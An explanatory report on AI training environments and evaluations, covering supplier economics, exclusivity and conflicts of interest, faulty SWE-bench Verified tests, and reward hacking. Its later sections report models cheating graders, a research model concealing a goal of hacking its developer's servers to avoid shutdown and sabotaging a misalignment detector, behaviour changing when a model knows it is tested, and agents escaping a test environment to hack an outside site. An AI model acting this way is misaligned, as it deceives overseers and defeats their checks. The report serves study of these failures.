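# Independence and knowledge sharing in the market for AI training environments and evaluations

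## How AI training environments and evaluations are made, and what contract research is

A training environment is a simulated setting in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model attempts tasks and receives scores for them. It has tools the model can use and a state that changes in response to the model's actions. AI companies use environments for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the scores on a model's attempts determine how the model changes. They build some environments in-house and buy others from outside firms, sometimes on terms that forbid the supplier from selling the same work to anyone else. An evaluation is a test used to measure what a model can do or how it behaves, rather than to train it. Outside organisations run some evaluations, and they depend on the company whose model they test for access to the model and sometimes for payment.

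For decades, drug makers have paid outside firms called contract research organisations (CROs) to run studies of their drugs. The history of CROs offers evidence on how payment, ownership and secrecy affect what testers find and what the public gets to read. CROs are more like outside AI evaluators, which also sell information about a product, than like environment suppliers, which sell part of the training process.

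### From a failing test to a trained model

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI companies for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They distinguish the environment from the tasks inside it. The environment consists of the actions the model can take (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a file system or a mock website. A task consists of a prompt that states an objective and a grader that scores the attempt. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. A copy of a spreadsheet application can host hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

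Coding gives the simplest example. A repository is the files that make up a program, together with the history of changes to them. Suppose a repository holds a small calendar library, and a user has complained that it gives February 2024 only 28 days. A test that checks whether the library gives that month 29 days will fail. The complaint can serve as the prompt, a working copy of the repository with some tools as the environment, and the test as the grader.

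AI companies produce such tasks in bulk. *GLM-5* (2026), the paper on a Chinese model of that name, describes a pipeline that starts from real reports of software issues. The pipeline determines how to install each program, builds a running copy and generates the commands that run its tests. A language model then writes code to read the test results, and the pipeline uses them to identify two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the repair and should pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests should pass both before and after, and are included to catch repairs that break something else. The pipeline produced more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages.

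*CWM* (2025) describes a code-writing model from Meta that was trained on tasks of this kind. The model receives a prompt containing the text of the issue, and it has four tools to run commands, edit a file, create a file and submit its answer. It can take up to 128 turns, reading files and running its own tests before it submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader then runs tests that the model has not seen.

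The score can be very crude. *VerlTool* (2025), which describes a software framework for this sort of training, gives 1 if the attempt ends normally and every test passes, and 0 otherwise. *CWM* also gives 1 for a full pass, but a failed patch scores 0 if it is similar enough to the known correct one and −1 if it is not. This lets the model learn something from issues it never fixes.

A single score says little about whether an attempt was good or the task was easy, so the model tries each task many times. One batch in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia's account of training a model of that name, contains 16 prompts with 64 attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts in all. The training program compares the attempts at the same task with one another. In its plainest form the comparison is a subtraction,

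A = R − μ,

where R is the score of one attempt, μ is the average score of all the attempts at that task, and A is the "advantage" of the attempt. If 16 of 64 attempts at the calendar task pass and the other 48 fail, with scores of 1 and 0, then μ is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. (*CWM* uses the same subtraction but gives longer attempts more weight in the average.) The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the steps in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. The updated model goes on to further tasks, and the cycle repeats.

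A task on which every attempt gets the same score therefore teaches the model nothing, because every advantage is zero. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. *CWM* drops issues that the model already solves more than 95 per cent of the time. For issues that the model never solved, the researchers at first put the hidden test in the prompt as a hint, which raised the success rate from zero to about 30 per cent, and removed the hint later in training. Much of the skill in making environments is in setting the difficulty correctly, and a buyer cannot tell from the task alone whether the supplier has done so.

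### Reward hacking

The update makes the model more likely to repeat whatever came before a high score. Reward hacking is getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task was meant to require. In the calendar example, a correct fix adds the leap-year rule to the library. A model could instead add one line that returns 29 for February 2024. The failing test would then pass, along with the tests that passed before, but the library would still be wrong about February 2028. Hiding the test doesn't prevent this, because the complaint in the prompt mentions February 2024.

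A hack can strongly affect training even when it is rare. If 63 honest attempts fail and the 64th passes by the shortcut, the shortcut has an advantage of 63/64, or about 0.98, and training pushes the model firmly towards it. Something similar can happen without trickery. *CWM* reports that gibberish could increase during training when some attempts containing it happened to succeed, and that the training program had to reject such attempts outright.

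Interviewees told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality in an environment, and that models had cheated by looking up solutions or by opening later versions of the repository, where the fix already existed. One founder of an environment company said that closing such gaps takes "many many iterations". In each round, the people doing this work learn a little more about how graders fail. This knowledge matters for safety because a faulty grader can train the same bad habit into any model trained with it.

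### One environment, three uses

The calendar task has uses besides reinforcement learning. It serves as an evaluation if people run the model on it and read the score without changing the weights, and as a source of example solutions if they train a model to imitate the attempts that passed. Barber and Denain list all three uses, and an employee of one startup estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for evaluations by ten or twenty to one.

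*CWM* shows how these uses can support each other. The researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning, selected its best attempts, trained an earlier version of the model on them, and repeated the process. Over successive rounds, the success rate of the version trained on these examples rose from 30 to 37 and then to 43 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used evaluation made of real software issues. *SWE-Universe* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, likewise uses one collection of environments both to select example solutions and for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised a mid-sized model's score from about 32 to 42 per cent on a multilingual evaluation of the same type.

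Gains like these are meaningful only if the model has not already trained on the evaluation. A model that has trained on the calendar task may reproduce the patch from memory, in which case passing does not show that it could find the next bug. This problem is called contamination. To guard against it, *CWM* removes from its training data every repository that appears in SWE-bench Verified, not just the particular issues, presumably because two issues in one repository share so much code. For programming-contest problems, it searches for near-duplicates of test questions. A stronger safeguard is a held-out set, a group of test items that the developer never receives and so cannot train on.

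Separating training material from testing material therefore depends on record-keeping. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes its training episodes as software issues "from benchmarks such as SWE-bench". A benchmark is a standard evaluation used to compare models. Whether a score is contaminated by training depends on exactly which items the model was trained on, and the AI company is best placed to know that. Suppliers may not know how their environments are used. Asked whether customers used the firm's environments for reinforcement learning or to generate examples, one founder told Barber and Denain that the question "would be pretty hard to answer".

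### What a contract research organisation does

The sponsor of a drug trial is the company or other body that starts the trial and takes responsibility for it. Investigators, typically doctors at hospitals and clinics known as trial sites, give the drug to participants and record what happens. The CRO works between the sponsor and the investigators. The US rules on trials of new drugs, published in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR) as *Investigational New Drug Application* (2026), define a CRO as an independent contractor that takes on one or more of the sponsor's obligations, such as designing the study plan, monitoring the work and preparing material for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator.

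A contract research organization (CRO) recruits trial sites and checks that each has qualified investigators, enough staff and suitable facilities. During the trial, its monitors visit the sites or inspect their records remotely. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of an international standard for trials, sets out what monitors should check. They confirm that participants were eligible and consented beforehand, that the site reports harmful events on time, and that the data sent to the sponsor match the site's own records. They also look for signs of manipulation, including figures that vary less than real patients' data would.

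The CRO may then gather the data from all the sites, follow up on errors and prepare the results for statistical analysis. Under the guideline, the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data, so that nobody can change them without leaving a trace. The sponsor also should not change an investigator's entries unless the investigator has agreed in advance.

How much of this work sponsors hand over varies a good deal. *Current practice and perspectives in CRO oversight*, a survey of German drug companies, describes a shift from hiring CROs for single jobs to handing whole studies to one preferred firm. *Strengthening clinical development activities and preparedness for vaccine manufacturers from emerging countries* reports that, of 26 vaccine makers, 23 let a CRO choose sites at least some of the time and 13 always outsourced data management and statistics. Only 8 of the 25 that answered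 the question about monitoring always outsourced it.

The sponsor still has responsibility for work it outsources. US rules require the sponsor and the CRO to put any transfer of duties in writing. The sponsor keeps any duties the document leaves out, and the CRO answers to the regulator for the duties it accepts. Under the international guideline, the sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility for participants' safety and the reliability of the data, however much it delegates.

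### Who pays, who owns the work, and who may publish

How free a tester is depends on who pays for the work, who owns it and its findings, and who may publish them; legal responsibility does not settle the question. Arog Pharmaceuticals' *Clinical Research Organization Master Services Agreement* (2018), a contract with the CRO arm of DAVA Oncology for trials of a cancer drug, specifies all of these terms. The two firms shared an address and the CRO had helped to set up Arog, so the contract illustrates such terms but does not show what is typical.

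Arog pays the CRO monthly on invoice, and if it ends a project early it owes 80 per cent of the budget still unpaid. This protects the CRO from a sudden loss of income on current work but does not guarantee it another project. Arog owns everything the CRO produces under the contract, and the CRO may use that material only to serve Arog. The CRO keeps the tools and methods it already had or developed separately, so it can use those for other clients, but not the findings. The CRO may not publish the results, or even refer to them, without Arog's written consent, except in disclosures that the law requires and confidential reports to officials about suspected violations.

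Other parties to a trial can have more freedom to publish. In the UT System's *Contract Research Organization Agreement*, a template from the University of Texas, the university keeps the right to publish and must send the sponsor a draft at least 60 days before submitting it. Arog's contract allows for the possibility that an investigator will be free to publish data that the CRO must keep secret. The British *Clinical Research Organisation Model Clinical Trial Agreement (CRO-mCTA)* puts money, intellectual property, confidentiality and publication in separate clauses. This is sensible, because a sponsor can pay for a study and still leave the tester free to publish it. Under the international guideline, sponsors should generally make trial results public, but if a sponsor fails to do so and the CRO has no right to publish, the sponsor may be the only party able to release them.

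In AI, these questions are slightly broader. An outside evaluator may take no fee but still be unable to work unless the AI company opens its model to testing, so control over access can give the company the same kind of influence as a fee. Independence here means that a tester can choose its methods, reach an unfavourable finding and publish it without losing pay, access or future work. Ownership and confidentiality terms determine whether an environment supplier can sell a task again or tell anyone what went wrong with it.

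Two things can go wrong under such contracts. A tester may not be free to report what it found, or may soften the finding to keep a client. Or the finding may be sound and honestly reported, but reach only the buyer who paid for it. For example, the firm that built the calendar task might notice the February 2024 shortcut and tell its customer, who repairs the grader. A second AI company, using a similar grader from a different supplier, would still be rewarding the same shortcut, and a more independent tester at the first company would not have prevented that.

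Buyers may keep quiet about defects in environments to protect confidential information. Barber and Denain say AI companies build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and a list of defective tasks would show competitors what a company was training its models to do. Rules about pay and publication rights address testers' fear of reporting bad news. Getting buyers to share defects requires some channel between competitors, which would be of little use if testers were still afraid to report what they found.

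## The sale of training environments to AI companies

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counted more than 35 start-ups selling training environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Many specialize in one field. Mechanize, for example, makes software-engineering tasks, and Halluminate simulates financial work. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, says it sells to four of the top five US AI companies with closed models and has annualized revenue in the tens of millions of dollars (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

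Start-ups compete with much larger data suppliers, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing. These suppliers used to sell mainly examples that people had written or labelled, but now sell environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that the suppliers' main attraction is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a big project faster than an AI company could hire. Mercor has a network of more than five million specialists, including doctors and lawyers, who write tasks and the rules for grading them.

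AI companies also build environments themselves, which avoids paying a supplier's margin. OpenAI is assembling its own team to produce training data, according to Kourabi and Patel, and xAI has hired people for this work since it started. Google has a further advantage because it owns the spreadsheet, document and email programs that other developers have to copy. Barber and Denain think that software makers in partnerships with AI companies, such as Shopify with OpenAI, probably contribute to environments based on their own products, although the terms of these partnerships are not public.

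Most of the suppliers' revenue comes from a few Western AI companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment suppliers. Anthropic is often a new supplier's first customer, and offers an exclusive contract and sometimes advice on building environments. They think it wants many suppliers to compete so that prices fall. They believe OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more. OpenAI buys through a central data team, according to the technology news site The Information, while at some other companies individual researchers often make their own contracts.

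The range of buyers is widening. In a talk in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor says its customers include several companies that build products on AI models, among them Harvey and Cognition. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), describes a growing business with large ordinary companies that want to adapt open models to their own work. Halluminate, by contrast, has chosen to sell only to leading AI companies for now.

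### What buyers pay

Suppliers rarely publish prices, so the best figures come from interviews. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people, nine by call and nine in writing, and another four people checked the findings for plausibility. The interviewees, some of them from newer developers known as "neolabs", are anonymous. They are not a random sample, so their answers show what some people in the market have seen but can't provide an average. Founders may also prefer to quote high prices, so a figure is more reliable when both a buyer and a seller give it.

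A founder and a neolab researcher both put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and other interviewees agreed. Very complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Contracts often come to six or seven figures per quarter. The neolab researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, and one founder said seven figures or more was common.

The price of the environment itself depends on how faithfully it copies the original website or product. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a simple copy of a website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging program.

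At these prices, $500,000 buys 250 tasks at the top of the usual range or 2,500 at the bottom. Mechanize estimates that training takes about $2,400 of computing per task, so training on the 2,500 cheaper tasks would cost $6 million, or 12 times their purchase price. A buyer that saves money by choosing poor tasks could waste much more on training with them, and the model may also learn bad behavior.

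Total spending is harder to establish. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic may have spent more or less. The sum is small compared with Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, $1 billion would be about 2.5 per cent of a year's computing bill.

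Mercor's revenue reached a yearly rate of $2 billion in June 2026, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026), but this is only a loose guide to the market's size because it covers everything Mercor sells. Investors expect growth. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its value a year earlier. The month before, the training firm micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on company data to build practice environments, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

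### The price of exclusivity

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly 4 to 5 times as much as non-exclusive ones. Two reports are weak evidence of a market price, and exclusive work may also be better or harder to make, which would explain part of the difference. Still, a simple model of the seller's choice shows that the ratio is plausible in a market with about five large buyers.

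Suppose a supplier can sell an environment to any number of buyers at a price p, or to a single buyer at kp. Making another copy costs almost nothing. If the supplier expects n non-exclusive sales, it is indifferent between the two when

np = kp, or n = k.

It does better from an exclusive deal if it expects fewer than k sales, and better from selling widely if it expects more.

If p is $500,000, the exclusive price is $2 million when k is 4 and $2.5 million when k is 5, so the buyer pays an extra $1.5 million or $2 million for the same environment. A supplier that is indifferent between exclusive and non-exclusive sale would otherwise have sold to four or five companies, so three or four others go without. The extra payment equals the total those companies would have paid.

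Few start-ups can count on that many sales. Suppose a supplier is sure of one customer and thinks each of four other large companies has a 50 per cent chance of buying. It expects 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 sales, worth $1.5 million, and should accept $2 million for exclusivity (k = 4). The supplier would be indifferent to that offer if each of the four had a 75 per cent chance of buying, and indifferent at k = 5 only if all four were certain to buy. Halluminate's four large customers show that a supplier can sell to competitors, though they may not all have bought the same environments. New buyers outside the leading AI companies should make exclusivity more expensive, because a supplier would give up more sales by agreeing to it.

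Exclusive deals seem to be common for now. Kourabi and Patel write that most of the start-ups they name supply their environments under exclusive contracts, with a few exceptions such as Prime Intellect, which publishes its environments openly. Exclusivity may be one reason so many start-ups have no more than three customers.

An exclusive contract covers a particular piece of work and does not stop other firms from building their own version, so a company that is shut out can often commission something similar elsewhere. The industry then pays several times for much the same environment, and each buyer has to find the faults in its grader on its own. If a supplier sells one environment to many companies, a faulty grader reaches all of them, but the supplier can also send them all the fix.

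Selling environments to more developers also spreads AI capabilities, which some people would consider a drawback. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments greatly improved their models.

### The case for exclusive contracts

An exclusive contract pays for work that might otherwise be too risky to start. If an environment costs $1 million to build and sells for $500,000, the supplier needs two customers to break even and may not find them. One exclusive sale at $2 million covers the cost twice. Exclusive contracts matter most to new firms with little money, some of which might not exist without an early one from Anthropic.

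Environments also go out of date quickly. Wu told Shao that the complexity of Halluminate's environments must roughly double every six to eight months, or grow about three to four times a year, to stay useful for training the best models. If a supplier waits a year for its fourth customer, the environment may by then be too easy for any of the leading companies' models.

The other reason to restrict sales is secrecy. Each additional buyer adds a way for tasks and answers to leak into training data and lose their value as tests. Selling to only one buyer gives less protection than keeping a held-out set, because that buyer has the tasks and can train on them.

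The argument about funding is the stronger of the two, but it justifies less secrecy than the contracts may impose. A supplier could promise not to sell an environment to anyone else and still be free to describe how the environment's grader failed. Such a description would do the buyer little harm if it left out what the task was for.

### What suppliers and buyers know about each other

Suppliers often don't know how much a fault matters, because they see little of what happens after delivery. Customers use environments in different ways, and those uses change over time. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies behind the leaders tend to use environments more for producing examples for models to imitate than for reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel report that AI companies reuse copied websites for later models and feed records of earlier attempts into other stages of training.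 A supplier might therefore repair a grader without learning which models had trained on the faulty version.

Buyers reveal their training priorities when they place an order. For example, a company that commissions 500 bookkeeping tasks reveals that it wants its next model to be good at bookkeeping. A supplier with several large customers may know the priorities of them all, so each customer has reason to care who owns the supplier.

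Scale AI was one of the largest data suppliers, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024 and all the leading AI companies as customers. In 2025 Meta, which competes with Scale's other customers in developing models, took a stake in Scale. Kourabi and Patel report that several AI companies then mostly stopped using Scale, to avoid showing Meta what data they most wanted. Some of Scale's staff moved to Meta, and some of them joined its safety and evaluation teams.

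Meta's stake may not explain the whole loss, since customers were already turning to suppliers such as Surge. Scale is also still in the market. It makes evaluations, and Shao notes that in February 2026 it said nearly half of its new data-training projects involved environments. But if Kourabi and Patel are right about the motive, customers left because a competitor might see their orders, without any complaint about the quality of Scale's work.

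Customers can leave a supplier only if another one can do the work. In March 2026 hackers took an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach. Foody told Lazarus that every leading AI company had expanded its relationship with Mercor since the breach, and that Mercor's customers included all of the "Magnificent Seven" US technology companies except Tesla. Meta is one of the seven, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Meta came back. Lazarus suggests that the customers who stayed may have been loyal or had no other supplier for work on that scale.

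### Investments by AI company insiders

Many of the ownership ties that became public in 2026 are personal investments by people who work at AI companies. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta invested in Halluminate. Employees of the same three companies and Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind invested in Bespoke Labs, which builds simulated firms for AI models to work in, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, invested in Plato, which makes simulated workplaces. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown invested in Deeptune.

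These holdings are less worrying than Meta's stake in Scale, because a small personal investment doesn't normally let the investor's employer see what other customers order. The risk is favouritism, since where researchers make their own contracts, someone who owns part of a supplier could profit from choosing it or be slow to complain about its faulty graders. The press accounts of these investments do not suggest that anyone has shown such favouritism, and people who use environments may invest in a supplier simply because they are good judges of who makes them well. AI companies could remove most of the risk by requiring staff to declare such holdings and stay out of purchases from those suppliers.

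Nvidia and Salesforce also invested in Mercor in its November funding round. Nvidia trains its own models and, if Foody's list of customers is right, buys from Mercor too. Salesforce makes some of the software that environment suppliers copy.

Mercor's purchase of Deeptune shows how investors, customers and suppliers can overlap. Deeptune had recreated hundreds of workplace applications in two years. Its customers already included leading AI companies and Mercor itself, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026). In March 2026 Deeptune raised $43 million, some of it from Foody personally. Less than four months later, Mercor bought the company for an undisclosed price. Foody told Lazarus that a possible purchase had been "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for investing.

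Dina saw a conflict of interest in this. Foody stood to gain from a high price as a shareholder in Deeptune, but as head of Mercor he should have wanted a low one. Mercor's other shareholders are the most directly exposed to that conflict.

Mercor now covers several parts of the market. It already wrote tasks and graders, and it publishes APEX, a set of benchmarks for professional work. In February 2026 it bought Sepal AI, a maker of benchmarks and environments, according to *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026) by Orrick, the law firm that advised Mercor. Through Deeptune, it also owns the simulated software in which the tasks run. Mercor can therefore publish a test on which AI companies compete and sell them environments that raise their scores on it.

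Halluminate does something similar on a smaller scale. In August 2026 it published a benchmark of 88 tasks based on company acquisitions, on which the best of seven models averaged 51 per cent. It also builds environments aimed at the kinds of weaknesses such tests reveal. Testing models is a sensible way to decide what to build, but it gives Halluminate a commercial reason to publish tests that make its environments look necessary. Buyers also have to trust the company to keep the test items out of the training tasks it sells.

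## Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and in Anthropic's training: what environment defects reveal

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used evaluation made of real software issues, is public, so anyone can inspect its tasks and graders. Each task has a repository, a written issue and hidden tests, as do many of the coding environments that suppliers sell. The benchmark's faults are therefore a fair guide to what might be wrong with private environments, which few people besides the supplier and the buyer can examine.

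The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python repositories, and some of its tests rejected correct fixes. To address this, OpenAI worked with software engineers in 2024 to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the faults that the review missed.

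### Answers in the repository's history

Each task gives the model a copy of a repository as it stood before somebody fixed the issue. Some copies also held commits (saved changes) from later dates, including the human fix. Models sometimes searched the history, found the fix and submitted it.

People outside the project noticed this in the public records of models' attempts. The maintainers had read many of these records but missed it, and believed that their code to remove the later commits worked. They corrected the benchmark once they knew, and thought that only recent models had exploited the leak, in a small fraction of runs. But their first search was quick, and they had no automatic way to check the other attempts.

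The same fault turned up in SWE-bench Pro, the newer benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement, even though its presence in the earlier benchmark had been publicized. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a post on a programming blog, describes experiments in which Zheng and colleagues found four ways around the benchmark's restrictions. One was the full commit history, which led some models to the solution with almost no exploration of the code.

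Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has published a fix. Its testing program deletes the repository's history before the model starts and restores it only for scoring. It also blocks the network, except for downloads from approved package registries. Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark this way and reports a growing gap between the strict scores and the ordinary ones. The restrictions make the tests less realistic, because programmers use history and the web in their work. Partly for this reason, Cursor prefers tests built from private code, and it has its own such test.

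### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, looked for tests that fail correct answers. It covered 138 tasks (27.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified) that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent).

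In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imports a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the task did not specify. One such task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. A further 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

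The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and impossible tasks are bound to be common among those. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. That is well above the earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent reported in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

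A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 would score at most 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 six months before. A further gain this close to the limit could easily come from the model guessing what a faulty test checks for, or having seen the answer.

OpenAI found signs of this in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

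To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce details of the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples of contamination but not how often it occurred. This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much of their scores came from memory.

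Outside researchers had found evidence of the same problem two months earlier. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025), they gave models very little context and asked them to locate the code that needed changing. They argue that success with so little context suggests the models remember the benchmark's tasks and are not just familiar with popular open-source projects.

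Some of the benchmark's tests have the opposite fault and accept wrong answers. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that the tests were often too weak to show whether a patch had resolved the issue, and used a language model to write more. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, asked software maintainers to review patches by five AI models and, for comparison, the original human fixes. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the AI patches that passed the automated grader.

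Narrow and wide tests lower a model's score, while leaks, contamination and weak tests raise it. Nobody can correct a published score without knowing which of these faults the benchmark has. The same faults can do more damage in training. If a grader rejects every correct solution to a task, only attempts that cheat can earn a reward, so training makes cheating more likely.

### What Anthropic's model learned from cheating

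In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. "Production" means that the study used real programming environments from Anthropic's own training. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that develops from narrow training.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers gave a pretrained model hints on getting rewards without doing the work, then trained it in programming environments where it could use them. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims, none of which the researchers had trained it to do.

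In one example, researchers asked the model about its goals. It reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down. It then reassured them that it wanted to help people. When the researchers wanted help with some of the study's code, the model also tried to undermine the study by writing a misalignment detector that was weaker than it should have been.

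The headline of IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that a model hid dangerous intent 70 per cent of the time. The figure describes a research model that Anthropic had deliberately led towards hacking, not the Claude models that customers use. Anthropic did not consider even the research models dangerous, because standard safety tests could still detect their misbehaviour, but it warned that this could change as models become more capable.

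The researchers then tried to prevent the damage. After safety training based on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming work. A company that tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

Changing the instructions in the training prompt worked much better. Prompts that strictly warned the model against hacking led to far more misalignment than prompts that said hacking was acceptable. The researchers think this is because a model with permission to hack does not learn to associate hacking with deception and sabotage. Giving the model this permission is called inoculation prompting, and the technique came from slightly earlier work by other researchers on training models to imitate examples. Anthropic uses it in training Claude as a backstop against undetected hacks.

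Inoculation prompting doesn't fix the environment. The model still learns to hack, so someone who wants working software may still get a patch that merely passes the tests. Repairing the grader deals with both problems, but someone has to find the fault first.

### Later evidence for and against

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a simple environment of their own. Its 103 programming problems have deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution tends to fail while a shortcut passes, much as in the worst of the tasks OpenAI audited.

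They ran the training five times in each of the main conditions and then tested the models for misbehaviour. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The models that learned to hack were cheating on nearly every attempt by the end of training, and had become clearly more misaligned. Models that had permission to hack cheated too, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack. Training on a repaired version of the environment also avoided the increase in misalignment.

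Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find faults, then put it through the same reinforcement learning without the permission in the prompt. After reading the documents, the model spoke well of hacking, even under hostile questioning, but this approval did not keep it from becoming misaligned once it learned to hack. Its combined misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in every run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents.

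Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's findings have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, learned a wide variety of hacks in 2026 and still scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests of broader misbehaviour. They may have learned separate tricks without any general change of character. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the further concern that common interventions can hide misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts.

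The disagreement is hard for outside researchers to resolve because Anthropic has not released its production environments. When they get a different result, they can't easily tell whether the model, the environments or the training method explains it. For now, it seems safest to assume that reward hacking can cause broad misalignment under some conditions that nobody has fully worked out.

Hacking can also pass from one model to another through examples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) measures hacking accurately by checking separately whether an attempt passes the tests and whether its mathematics is correct. Models learned to hack by imitating example solutions, even when as few as 1 per cent of the solutions contained hacks. Later reinforcement learning strengthened this behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task. AI companies often use environments to produce such examples,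 so a faulty grader could affect models that never trained in its environment.

A related worry is that models learn to act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. In July 2026 OpenAI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research published a study of this behavior. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

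Models now on the market still cheat. The security start-up Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Cheating can also affect systems outside the test, as it did in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

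A low cheating rate may partly reflect the model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added a line to an environment's prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice tested a single environment over a couple of days and calls the findings very tentative.

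### Public faults and private ones

Outsiders could find so much wrong with SWE-bench Verified because they had the tasks, the tests and, in the case of the leaked fixes, the records of models' attempts. Somebody found the leak by reading those records. The tasks alone might not have revealed it, since the maintainers thought they had removed the later commits.

The same openness helped make the benchmark unreliable, because public problems and solutions end up in training data. OpenAI now wants more tests that experts write privately. This should reduce contamination, but fewer people will be able to check the tests. Even after three engineers had reviewed each problem, SWE-bench Verified still had at least 82 faulty tasks. Private environments may be better made, but people outside the market have no way to know.

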